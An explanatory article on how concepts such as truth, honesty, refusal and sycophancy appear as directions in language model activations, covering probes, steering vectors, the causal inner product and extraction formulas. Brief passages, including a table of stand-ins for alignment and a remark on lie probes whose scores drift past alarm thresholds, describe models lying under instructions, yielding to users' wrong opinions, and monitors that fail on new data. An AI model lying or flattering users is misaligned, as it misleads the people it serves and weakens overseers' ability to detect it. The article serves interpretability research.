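# The Geometry of Alignment, Honesty and Related Concepts in Language Model Activations

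## How activations can represent an abstract concept

Large language models are programs that predict the next piece of a text. The long lists of numbers that a model computes while it processes a text are its activations. Some properties of a text correspond to simple geometric patterns among these lists. For instance, the activations for enthusiastic film reviews tend to lie to one side of those for hostile reviews. A concept direction is a vector along which the activations for examples with a concept differ in this way from those for examples without it. Researchers look for such directions for honesty, deception, refusal and similar concepts because a dependable one would let people monitor a model's internal state as well as its answers, and perhaps change that state. Whether a direction is dependable depends largely on whether it still represents the same concept when the texts, the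 prompt or the model change.

### From a token to a vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes in five steps how a transformer turns text into a prediction. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with a number, so that "cat" might become 1777. The model uses a lookup table to turn this number into a vector, a list of d numbers such as (0.41, …, 0.97), and adds information about the token's position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. A matrix converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

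The layers do the work that matters for abstract concepts. Each has two parts, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe in detail: attention, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes one token's vector at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and every token has its own. After layer ℓ it equals

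h(ℓ) = h(0) + u(1) + u(2) + … + u(ℓ),

where h(0) is the vector from the lookup table and u(k) is everything that layer k added.

Because the stream is a sum, whatever layer 5 wrote is still part of the total at layer 20 unless a later layer has added its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. Because the layers share one stream, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) treats a direction from one layer as a direction in the whole stream. The architecture allows this, but the direction may not mean the same thing in later layers.

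Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role. If the whole stream were rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it were rotated to match, the model would behave identically. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate to represent honesty, so researchers look for directions that combine many coordinates. Some newer designs keep several parallel streams for each token, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most existing interpretability tools do not carry over to them directly.

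Even a short text produces many activations. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and d = 4,096, so a 20-token statement produces 640 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. To get a single activation for that statement, a researcher has to choose a layer and a token. The last token is a natural choice for single statements because tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can contain information from the entire input. For longer answers, a study may instead average over all the tokens. Averaging favours features that persist through the answer, such as its tone, and dilutes those that appear in only two or three tokens, as a lie about one date might. Two studies of honesty in the same model can therefore examine quite different vectors.

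### Projection, cosine similarity and random directions

A two-dimensional example with an activation h = (3, 4) and a direction v = (4, 3) shows how researchers measure directions. The dot product of h and v is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing the dot product by the length of v gives the projection of h onto v, 24/5 = 4.8, which is how far h extends along v. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, 24/25 = 0.96. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3), and −1 for opposite ones. Doubling h to (6, 8) doubles the projection to 9.6 but leaves the cosine at 0.96. Researchers therefore use projections to score how strongly an activation expresses a concept, and cosines to compare one direction with another.

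Cosines have to be judged differently in thousands of dimensions than in two, because random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are usually almost perpendicular. If we rotate the axes so that one unit vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with a random unit vector is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is favoured, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and about 95% of random pairs meet at an angle between 88.2 and 91.8 degrees. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proves that the chance of the angle differing from 90 degrees by ε or more is at most a constant times √d (cos ε)^(d−2). For a difference of ten degrees in 4,096 dimensions, this bound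 is the constant times 4 × 10⁻²⁶.

By this measure, a cosine of 0.1 between two concept directions is more than six standard deviations from chance, small as it looks. A cosine near zero is what any two arbitrary vectors would give, so it is little evidence of whether two concepts are independent in any interesting sense. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how right angles between unrelated concepts were taken as evidence for an influential theory, until critics observed that random concepts are nearly perpendicular too.

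The 1/√d baseline assumes that all directions are equally likely, but real activations tend to point in similar directions, as Ferrando and colleagues note. A comparison with shuffled labels is therefore usually fairer. Angles also depend on the choice of coordinates, because stretching some axes more than others can change them, though rotation does not.

A layer can represent more concepts if their directions only have to be nearly perpendicular. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that the number of concepts a layer can hold grows exponentially with its dimension, and that simple linear readouts can still recover each concept if any one text involves only a few. For m concepts with k active at once, on the order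 of k² log m dimensions are enough.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that directions in a vector space can represent meaning predates transformers. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that word vectors could be added and subtracted to solve analogies. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector close to "queen". The method was less reliable than its fame suggests. According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. Later work on image networks showed that simple linear classifiers could detect properties such as the presence of a dog from a network's activations, and could do so more easily in deeper layers. By 2022 the general claim was known as the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted five papers that had used the phrase by the end of that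 year, and 612 by December 2025.

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak and a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak form holds that some or many of the concepts a network uses correspond to directions in its activations, while the strong form holds that all or nearly all of them do. Smith considered the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because even many examples of linearly represented concepts don't show how the network represents the rest.

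One reason to expect at least some linearity is that layers read from the residual stream through linear maps, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a concept in a single step if the concept has its own direction. Another is that most models rescale the stream before each layer reads it, which preserves direction better than length. One clear exception is the days of the week, which several models arrange in a circle rather than along a single line. A circle suits them because they repeat.

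The weak form, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute. If a concept has no direction, a defender can reply that it was never among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name a model, a location in the model, a concept and a dataset. Their best example is a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained on its activations to tell whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The network had represented the board all along, but in terms that the first experimenters had not tried. A failed search for honesty may likewise mean that researchers tried the wrong description, since the right one is far less obvious than in Othello.

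A successful search under the weak form does not establish the further properties that people often assume along with it, and each of these needs a separate test. Braun lists them: one direction represents the concept across contexts and languages, distance along it tracks the strength of the concept, and moving along it does not change other concepts.

A direction is also only one of the shapes that a concept might take:

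- A direction is a single line with an orientation. One number, the projection, says how much of the concept an activation has, and the opposite direction stands for its absence or its contrary.
- A subspace consists of all the combinations of several directions, as a plane does of two. A concept with several independent aspects may need one, and a single direction then captures just one aspect.
- A cone contains only the combinations with positive weights. Several different directions may each express the concept, while their opposites lie outside the cone.
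- A cluster is a region around a centre. What counts is closeness to the centre, so an activation that moves too far in the "right" direction leaves the cluster again.
- On a curved surface, such as the circle of weekdays, a straight line is a good guide over short distances only.

A linear classifier can score well on several of these shapes. For example, it can easily separate two compact clusters, so high accuracy alone does not show that the model represents the concept as a direction.

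### Abstract concepts and the stand-ins for alignment

Gender and plurality are convenient to study because particular words express them, whereas the truth of a statement depends on how its words combine. No single word in "The world is flat" is false. Hostility also depends on context: in Braun's example "He called me an idiot, but he was just joking", the most hostile word belongs to a harmless sentence. Lies rarely mention lying. A model has to assemble anything it computes about such concepts from context over several layers, and the result may appear at a token that seems unrelated to the concept.

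Abstract concepts are also harder to label consistently, and a direction found from labelled examples depends on the annotators' decisions. Two annotators will agree that "queen" is feminine but may well disagree on whether a warm reply to a mediocre poem is flattery or good manners. Smith asks whether even "dog" is one concept or a bundle of breeds, and honesty must be at least as divisible, into accuracy, candour, promise-keeping and more.

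Abstract concepts also correlate with style and topic. If the true statements in a dataset come from an encyclopedia and the false ones from internet forums, the direction between them may mostly encode prose style. Some concepts also overlap inherently. Toxic text, for example, usually has negative sentiment. Braun cites an experiment by Zou and colleagues (2023) in which pushing a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

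"Alignment", meaning that a model has the aims its developers intend, has all of these problems, and no study measures it directly. Researchers label narrower concepts instead, and the question "What is the capital of Australia?" shows how the usual ones differ.

| Stand-in | What the label records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of a statement | Whether a sentence is correct, whoever wrote it | "Sydney is the capital of Australia" counts as false |
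| Lying | Whether the model asserts what its answers elsewhere contradict | It says "Canberra" to a neutral question and "Sydney" when its instructions call for deception |
| Sycophancy | Whether the answer bends towards the user's opinion | It drops "Canberra" after the user insists on Sydney |
| Refusal | Whether the model declines the request | It gives no answer |
| Harmful persona | Whether the answers express a malicious character | It misleads the user here and gives dangerous advice on other subjects |

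These can easily differ. A model that has never learned the right answer can wrongly say "Sydney" without lying, and refusal is desirable or useless depending on the request. The survey by Lee and colleagues includes linear representations of truthfulness, honesty, deception, refusal and sycophancy, found in different models and with different data. Each is evidence only about its own label, so researchers would have to show that the directions agree before using them to claim that there is an "alignment direction".

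### Reading and changing a direction

In 2023 Zou and colleagues grouped much of this work under the name representation engineering. They start with a whole concept, such as honesty, and look for how the activations represent it, whereas the older programme of mechanistic interpretability builds up from single neurons and the circuits that connect them. Their approach includes methods for reading concepts and methods for controlling them, and both reuse the arithmetic above.

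The basic tool for reading activations is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses the standard version, logistic regression, which takes the dot product of an activation with a learned vector, adds a learned offset, and converts the result to a probability. For the earlier activation h = (3, 4), a learned vector of (0.8, 0.6) and an offset of −4 give a score of 4.8 − 4 = 0.8, which converts to a probability of about 69%.

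Researchers often judge a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three lies receive scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest answers receive 0.5 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a probe can keep a perfect AUROC on new data even when every score has drifted past the threshold an operator set for raising an alarm.

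The controlling tools change activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction. For example, adding 5 × (0.8, 0.6) to (3, 4) gives (7, 7) and raises the projection from 4.8 to 9.8. Ablation removes the part along the direction, here 4.8 × (0.8, 0.6), and leaves (−0.84, 1.12), whose projection is zero. If the model's behaviour then changes in the way expected for the concept, the direction has some causal influence on that behaviour. A probe cannot establish this, because activations may contain information that does not affect the output.

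The best vector for detecting a concept in a model's activations may not be the best one for adding that concept. Garg and colleagues make this point precise. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". A probe for "cat" has to ignore happiness, and (1, −1) does so because its dot product with (1, 1) is zero. But this vector is at 45 degrees to the one the model uses for "cat". Steering with it strengthens "cat" and also weakens "happy", while steering with (1, 0) changes only "cat". For the same reason, a highly accurate honesty probe may be a poor steering vector.

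Researchers apply these tools to two kinds of model. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers train it further on sample dialogues and judgements of its answers to produce an instruct model, which responds to users as an assistant. The two usually have the same number of layers and the same d, so a researcher can try a direction from one on the other without converting it. Both kinds process true and false statements, but refusal and sycophancy presuppose an assistant answering a user, and most work on them uses instruct models.

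## What mathematics says about directions and angles

The cosine between two concept directions is informative only if the angle between them is a real property of the model. A model's predictions alone do not determine this angle. Two sets of vectors can produce identical next-word probabilities even though the angles between vectors in one set differ from those in the other.

### Identical predictions from different angles

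The last step of a language model combines two kinds of vector. The context vector λ(x) is the final activation that the network computes from the text x, and the word vector γ(y) is a fixed vector that the model stores for each token y in its vocabulary. The score of y as the next token is the dot product λ(x)·γ(y), and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)),

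where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

Now take an invertible matrix A, which is one whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Multiply every word vector by A and every context vector by the inverse transpose A⁻ᵀ, which is A⁻¹ with its rows and columns exchanged. The new score is

(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λ·γ.

Every score and probability stays the same, but the angles can change. Suppose the direction from masculine to feminine words is (1, 0), the direction from English to French words is (0, 1), and the context vector is (2, 3). The context vector's dot products with the two directions are 2 and 3. If A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the two directions become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the context vector becomes (2, 1). The dot products are still 2 and 3, but the angle between the two directions has shrunk from 90 degrees to 45.

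Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer one version to the other. They conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary cosines to be meaningful.

Linearity is more robust. If "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man", the two differences remain parallel after multiplication by A. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the theorem in *All or None* (2024) generalizes this by showing that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

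### An inner product based on the vocabulary

Park and colleagues responded by looking for a better way to measure angles. They define a concept as something that can change in the output while everything else stays fixed, and specify it by counterfactual pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" for gender. The concept has a linear representation among the word vectors if the difference within every pair is a positive multiple of the same vector, γ_W.

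Such a vector works as a probe. For any context, the denominators in the softmax formula cancel, so

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")),

which is a positive multiple of λ·γ_W. Unlike a trained probe, γ_W does not pick up accidental correlations. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French might partly detect maleness, but a vector from pairs that differ only in language would not.

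Steering needs a vector on the context side, λ_W. When W is gender, adding λ_W should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making "roi" more likely relative to "king". This requires λ_W·γ_W to be positive and λ_W·γ_Z to be zero for every concept Z that can vary independently of W. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable because all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi", "reine"). English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot change from English into both.

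An inner product is a rule that turns two vectors into a number and thereby defines lengths and angles; the dot product is the usual one. Park and colleagues wanted an inner product that puts separable concepts at right angles. They assumed that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept tells us almost nothing about its value for a separable one. From this they derived a family of suitable inner products, with one free scale for each of d concepts. Setting all the scales to 1 gives the causal inner product:

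⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The formula is equivalent to whitening the word vectors and then taking ordinary dot products. Multiplying a reading vector γ_W by the inverse of this matrix also gives the steering vector λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W.

The formula removes the ambiguity in the example. Suppose the covariance matrix was originally the identity matrix, so that the causal and ordinary angles agreed. After multiplication by A it has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). With this inverse, the inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is zero, so gender and language are at right angles again. The same cancellation works for any A. (The covariance-weighted cosine, which some studies use to compare probes, relies on the covariance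 of activations instead.)

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Meta's open model LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts that included verb forms, gender and pairs of languages. To check whether the word pairs for a concept shared a direction, they estimated the direction from all but one of the pairs and measured how well the remaining pair lined up with it. The pairs lined up much better than random word pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. Most concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, with understandable exceptions among related verb forms and among language pairs. Steering also worked as predicted. When they added increasing multiples of the gender vector after "Long live the", "queen" became more likely than "king", while the relative likelihood of "king" and "King" did not change.

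The theory covers the last layer and requires concepts whose value can be read from a single output word. Honesty does not meet this requirement, because whether a word is honest depends on the context. "Canberra" and "Sydney" might form an honest–dishonest pair after a question about Australia's capital, but in another context the same words have nothing to do with lying. The theorems therefore do not provide an honesty direction. Most studies of honesty also use activations from intermediate layers, which Park and colleagues did not analyse.

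### Hierarchies and random words

Many concepts have no natural opposite. A word can be about an animal, but there is no counterfactual partner that is its "non-animal" version. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, therefore represent "is an animal" by a vector with a definite length. A simple category with several members, such as mammal, bird and fish, becomes a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to any number of corners. For a broader concept and a narrower one inside it, the theory predicts

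v_animal·(v_mammal − v_animal) = 0.

The vector added to "animal" to get "mammal" should be perpendicular to the animal vector. For instance, if v_animal is (2, 0), v_mammal could be (2, 1). Park and colleagues found approximately this pattern under the causal inner product for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in Google's Gemma model.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) obtained similar results from random data. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Take n perpendicular vectors of length 1, call them all "animals", and call m of them "mammals" as well. Let p be the average of the animals and c the average of the mammals. The dot products c·p and p·p are both 1/n, so p·(c − p) is zero, which means that p is at a right angle to c − p. The labels are arbitrary, and the right angle comes entirely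 from the overlap between the two lists.

Comparing the result with an unrelated parent concept does not solve the problem. As Lee and colleagues observe, a random vector r is nearly perpendicular to the mammal vector, so r·(v_mammal − r) is approximately −|r|². If the two vectors are equally long, the cosine is about −0.71. The contrast between this figure and the real parent's cosine of zero would appear whatever the model had learned. The same survey notes that whitening can by itself make random vectors nearly perpendicular, so right angles under the causal inner product are weak evidence for the theory.

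Some hierarchical structure survives the criticism. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) examines the axes along which the vectors for a group of related concepts vary most. The leading axes separate the broad branches of a hierarchy, and later ones separate finer branches. The pattern follows from how often words appear near one another. It occurs in older word vectors and in large language models, and it does not require concept directions to be exactly perpendicular. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the search to layers before the last and to names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" within "baseball player". Its method learns a linear map from the narrower concept's activation at an earlier layer to the broader concept's activation at a later one.

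### A test across languages

If the causal inner product describes how models organise meaning, it should help to carry a concept from one language to another. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested this in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* on 17 models and four language pairs. They whitened each language's vectors with the covariance of its word vectors, found the rotation that best matched the two languages, and used it to carry over a concept direction. They then measured the cosine between the carried-over direction and the one found directly in the second language.

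The control used a false covariance matrix that stretched by the same amounts as the real one, but along randomly chosen axes. If the real axes mattered, the false matrix should have done worse. The real matrix beat a plain rotation without whitening 50.3% of the time, and the false one beat it 51.0% of the time. The average gain in cosine was about 0.001 for both, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.95).

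The result is stronger evidence against a practical use of the causal inner product than against the theorem behind it. The study took its concept directions from final-layer activations, which are context vectors, but Cov(γ)⁻¹ defines angles between word vectors. Context vectors need the opposite rescaling, just as they needed A⁻ᵀ when the word vectors were multiplied by A. A version that used the opposite rescaling might do better.

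Acharya and colleagues also found that differences between word vectors lie mainly along axes where word vectors vary a lot, while concept directions in activations lie mainly along axes where those vectors vary little. When axes are added in order of decreasing variance, those needed to account for half of a concept direction's squared length cover 93% of the variance on average, compared with 76% for a random direction. Subtracting paired activations could produce this result by cancelling whatever the pairs share, but the pattern also appeared in linear probes and in features that another network had learned without subtraction. We would expect something similar from the formula λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, because the inverse covariance shrinks a vector along high-variance axes and stretches it along low-variance ones. The distinction between reading vectors and steering vectors therefore has better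 support than the claim about right angles.

### Which changes count as mere redescription

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalise the problem in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, each incomplete until its author says which transformations of the activations merely redescribe the same representation. A group is, roughly, a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, and a group action specifies what they do to the vectors. A claim that remains true under more transformations depends less on a particular set of coordinates.

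| Transformations that count as redescription | What they preserve | A claim that survives them |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Parallel differences, and whether a linear probe with an offset can separate two classes | Honest and dishonest answers are linearly separable |
| Rotation, uniform rescaling and a shift | Angles and cosines as well | The honesty and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular |
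| Rotation and a shift | Lengths and distances as well | Adding a vector of length 5 makes answers more honest |

Yao and colleagues also want researchers to specify what kind of object they have found, how they found it and what they claim about it. Probes and steering vectors show why the kind of object matters. Both are lists of d numbers, but they change differently when a matrix A transforms the activations. A steering vector v computed as a difference of means becomes Av, while a probe w must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same readings. Suppose both start as (1, 0), so their cosine is 1. With the matrix A from the earlier example, the steering vector stays (1, 0) and the probe becomes (1, −1), so their cosine falls to 0.71 even though the probe's reading for every example is unchanged. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends on the choice of inner product.

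One vector can support two different claims. In a study of refusal, Arditi and colleagues (2024) added a difference-of-means vector to the activations, where the vector's length matters, and also removed the activations' component along it, which depends only on the vector's direction. Both interventions worked. Yao and colleagues do not dispute either result but object to treating them as evidence for a single claim about "the refusal direction".

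The network's architecture restricts the choice of transformations. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) notes that the additive residual stream and the usual normalisation step, which divides each vector by a measure of its ordinary length, give the origin and ordinary length a special role. Unlike rotation, uneven stretching changes vectors' lengths and so, in general, the input to the next layer. This makes ordinary cosines more defensible in the residual stream than the argument from predictions suggests.

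Inside attention, the model itself takes the dot product of a query vector from one token and a key vector from another. In the basic design, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves all these dot products unchanged. The angle between two keys is therefore as arbitrary as the angle between two word vectors.

Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one particular set of parameters, so its angles are facts about that model even if other parameters could have produced the same outputs. But they think more general claims require evidence that the angles are stable across training runs. A cosine measured for honesty in one model may therefore be accurate but give little information about the next model.

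### How a truth direction could arise

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models come to represent truth linearly because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the second more accurately.

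Ravfogel and colleagues used annotated news articles to check that falsehoods cluster. About 2.1% of the event descriptions were labeled "certain-false". Two descriptions from the same article both had this label 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. This support is indirect, because labels of this type apply to events that an article presents as not having happened, so an accurate report that a merger fell through would count.

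Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial language in which every text has four parts, such as "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both answers are correct; otherwise both are random. If there are many possible answers, knowing which kind of text it is reading saves the model

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second answer. The saving is a full bit when half the texts are true, and only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

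A single-layer transformer learned to use this by comparing the answer in the text with the answer it had memorised. In a simplified version, "France's capital" contributes the vector for Paris minus the vector for France, and "Paris" contributes the vector for France minus the vector for Paris, so the two contributions cancel. If the text says "Rome" instead, the second contribution is the vector for Italy minus the vector for Rome, so four perpendicular vectors remain. If each has length 1, their sum has length 2.

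At this stage no flat boundary separates true from false, because the true examples sit at the centre and the false ones lie around them in many directions. Normalisation, which divides each activation by its length, makes a flat boundary possible. Suppose each activation also has a constant component of 3. A true example has length 3, so its constant component becomes 1 after normalisation. A false example at distance 2 from the centre has length √(9 + 4) ≈ 3.6, so its constant component becomes 0.83. A threshold of 0.9 on the constant component now separates them. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that their simplified model has a linear separator at the answer token with normalisation but not without it.

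In the main experiment, with ρ = 0.99, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but the truth direction did not appear until about 7,500, when it emerged abruptly. It also emerged when 99.9% of texts were true, though later. When all texts were true, a model that also had to learn its attention pattern developed no such direction. Small transformers trained on English sentences also memorised first and developed linear separation later.

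There is some evidence of similar behaviour in Llama-3-8B, a full-sized model. Two false sentences before a question about someone's language made the correct answer 4.55 times less probable than two true sentences did. Adding the difference between the average true and average false activations tended to raise the probability of the correct answer again. This fits the proposed explanation but does not show that the large model computes truth by the same cancellation, and Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as only one possibility.

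Two features of the experiments limit what they show about honesty. "True" means the most frequent answer in the training data, so a widespread misconception would count as true. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained the models that used English sentences on only one type of fact at a time, such as where people work, and left generalisation between types to later research. Their theory explains how a truth direction can form for one type of fact, but not why the same direction should work for geography, arithmetic and biography.

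### How concept vectors become parallel

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) presents a more general theory of whether a direction carries over from one context to another. In its example, the two concepts are shape and colour, and the vector from circle to square is measured among red objects and again among blue ones. The abstraction score, α, is the cosine between these two vectors, which neuroscientists call parallelism. A score of 1 means that shape has the same direction whatever the colour. For honesty, we can read "shape" as truth and "colour" as topic.

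To see what lowers the score, write the red vector as s + k and the blue one as s − k, where s is the effect of shape that both colours share and k is a perpendicular part that reverses with colour. If ν is the ratio |k|²/|s|², the cosine is

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν).

The inputs and the training targets each have their own ratio, ν_x and ν_y. For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps, Yang and colleagues derived the whole course of learning exactly, under some symmetry assumptions. The score ends at

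α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

For example, ratios of 0.25 in the inputs and 0.04 in the targets give a final score of 0.82. The score reaches 1 if the colour-dependent part is absent from either the inputs or the targets. An earlier theoretical paper, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), predicted perfectly parallel vectors at the end of training. The newer theory also allows for imperfectly parallel vectors, which experiments usually find. Next-token prediction may well produce such vectors, because the many possible continuations make the targets noisy.

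The size of the network's initial weights affects how the score changes during training, but not its final value. With very small initial weights, the score can come close to 1 and stay there for a long time before falling. Extra layers raise the final score if the concept vectors are more parallel in the targets than in the inputs. Yang and colleagues also proved that, in very wide networks, two common types of nonlinear step never raise a positive score and generally reduce it.

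The score matters in practice because it predicts how well a probe transfers. If a probe trained on red objects is tested on blue ones, its error rate is approximately

Φ(−α·D / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, D is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, and σ is the spread of the blue examples along the probe. If D/2σ is 2, the error is 2.3% for a score of 1, 16% for a score of 0.5 and 50% for a score of 0. These figures assume that someone has moved the probe's threshold to the midpoint of the blue examples. A probe for lies that keeps its old threshold on a new topic could do considerably worse.

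Yang and colleagues tested one consequence of the theory on Gemma 4, using 18 concepts such as the change from English to Spanish. When they removed the nonlinear step just before the activations they measured, the score rose for all 18 concepts. Probe transfer improved or stayed the same for 17 of them, though the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

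## How concept directions are extracted and compared

Researchers estimate a concept vector from a few hundred or a few thousand texts, and the result depends on which texts, layer, token and formula they choose. Theories of how models learn these vectors can treat them as already known.

### From contrasting texts to a tested direction

Extracting a concept direction begins with examples that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) studied sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba using 100 pairs of messages across 25 topics. Each pair had one pleased and one annoyed message on the same topic. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had a language model write true claims and then make each one false in varied ways,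 such as adding "not", changing a number or substituting a wrong fact. If every false statement had contained "not", the resulting direction might have represented negation instead of truth.

The researcher then runs the examples through the model and records activations at the candidate layers and tokens. Ying and colleagues recorded every fifth layer of Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on the last token, on the average over the answer's tokens, and on every token separately, and settled on the average at layer 33. They chose this combination because probes trained on one kind of truth worked best on other kinds there, so their later figures for transfer between these kinds may be slightly too high. Said and colleagues avoided this problem by using ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen for testing.

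To test a direction, the researcher projects new activations onto it and compares the resulting scores with the examples' labels. The test examples should cover new topics as well as new sentences. If messages about a late train appear in both the training and the test data, a direction may do well partly because it tracks words about train journeys.

### Three formulas and why they disagree

Let μ₊ be the average activation of the examples with the concept, and μ₋ the average of those without it. The simplest direction is the difference of means:

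v = μ₊ − μ₋.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also takes account of how much the examples vary within each class. If Σ is the covariance matrix of this variation, the LDA direction is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Logistic regression has no closed formula. A program searches for the vector w and offset b that minimise

average of log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b))) + λ|w|²,

where h is an activation and y is 1 for examples with the concept and −1 for the others. The first term is large when the probe is confidently wrong, and the second discourages large weights. A linear support vector machine, which *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses alongside logistic regression and the mean difference, replaces the first term with one that is zero for examples well on the correct side of the boundary.

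The mean-difference and LDA directions can differ widely. Suppose dishonest answers average 10 units higher than honest ones on one coordinate and 1 unit higher on another, and that within each class the standard deviations are 10 and 1. The mean difference is (10, 1), which points almost entirely along the first coordinate because the gap there is larger. But both gaps equal one standard deviation. LDA divides each gap by that coordinate's variance, which gives (0.1, 1). The cosine between the two directions is only 0.2. If the data are normally distributed and the threshold is at the midpoint, the mean difference classifies 69% of answers correctly and LDA 76%.

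The two formulas agree if the noise is equally large in every direction. Logistic regression approaches the LDA direction when the data are plentiful and normally distributed, with the same covariance in both classes. With fewer examples than dimensions, many directions usually separate the training data perfectly, and the direction logistic regression gives depends on the penalty λ. If λ is so large that w stays close to zero, every example has nearly the same influence, and w is nearly parallel to the mean difference when the classes are of equal size.

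Researchers who decode brain recordings have long faced the same disagreement. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* explains that an electrode's weight may reflect its relevance to the task or its use in cancelling noise from other electrodes. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses a correction from Haufe and colleagues that multiplies the weights by the covariance of the recordings. In the example above, the same multiplication turns the LDA probe (0.1, 1) back into the mean difference (10, 1).

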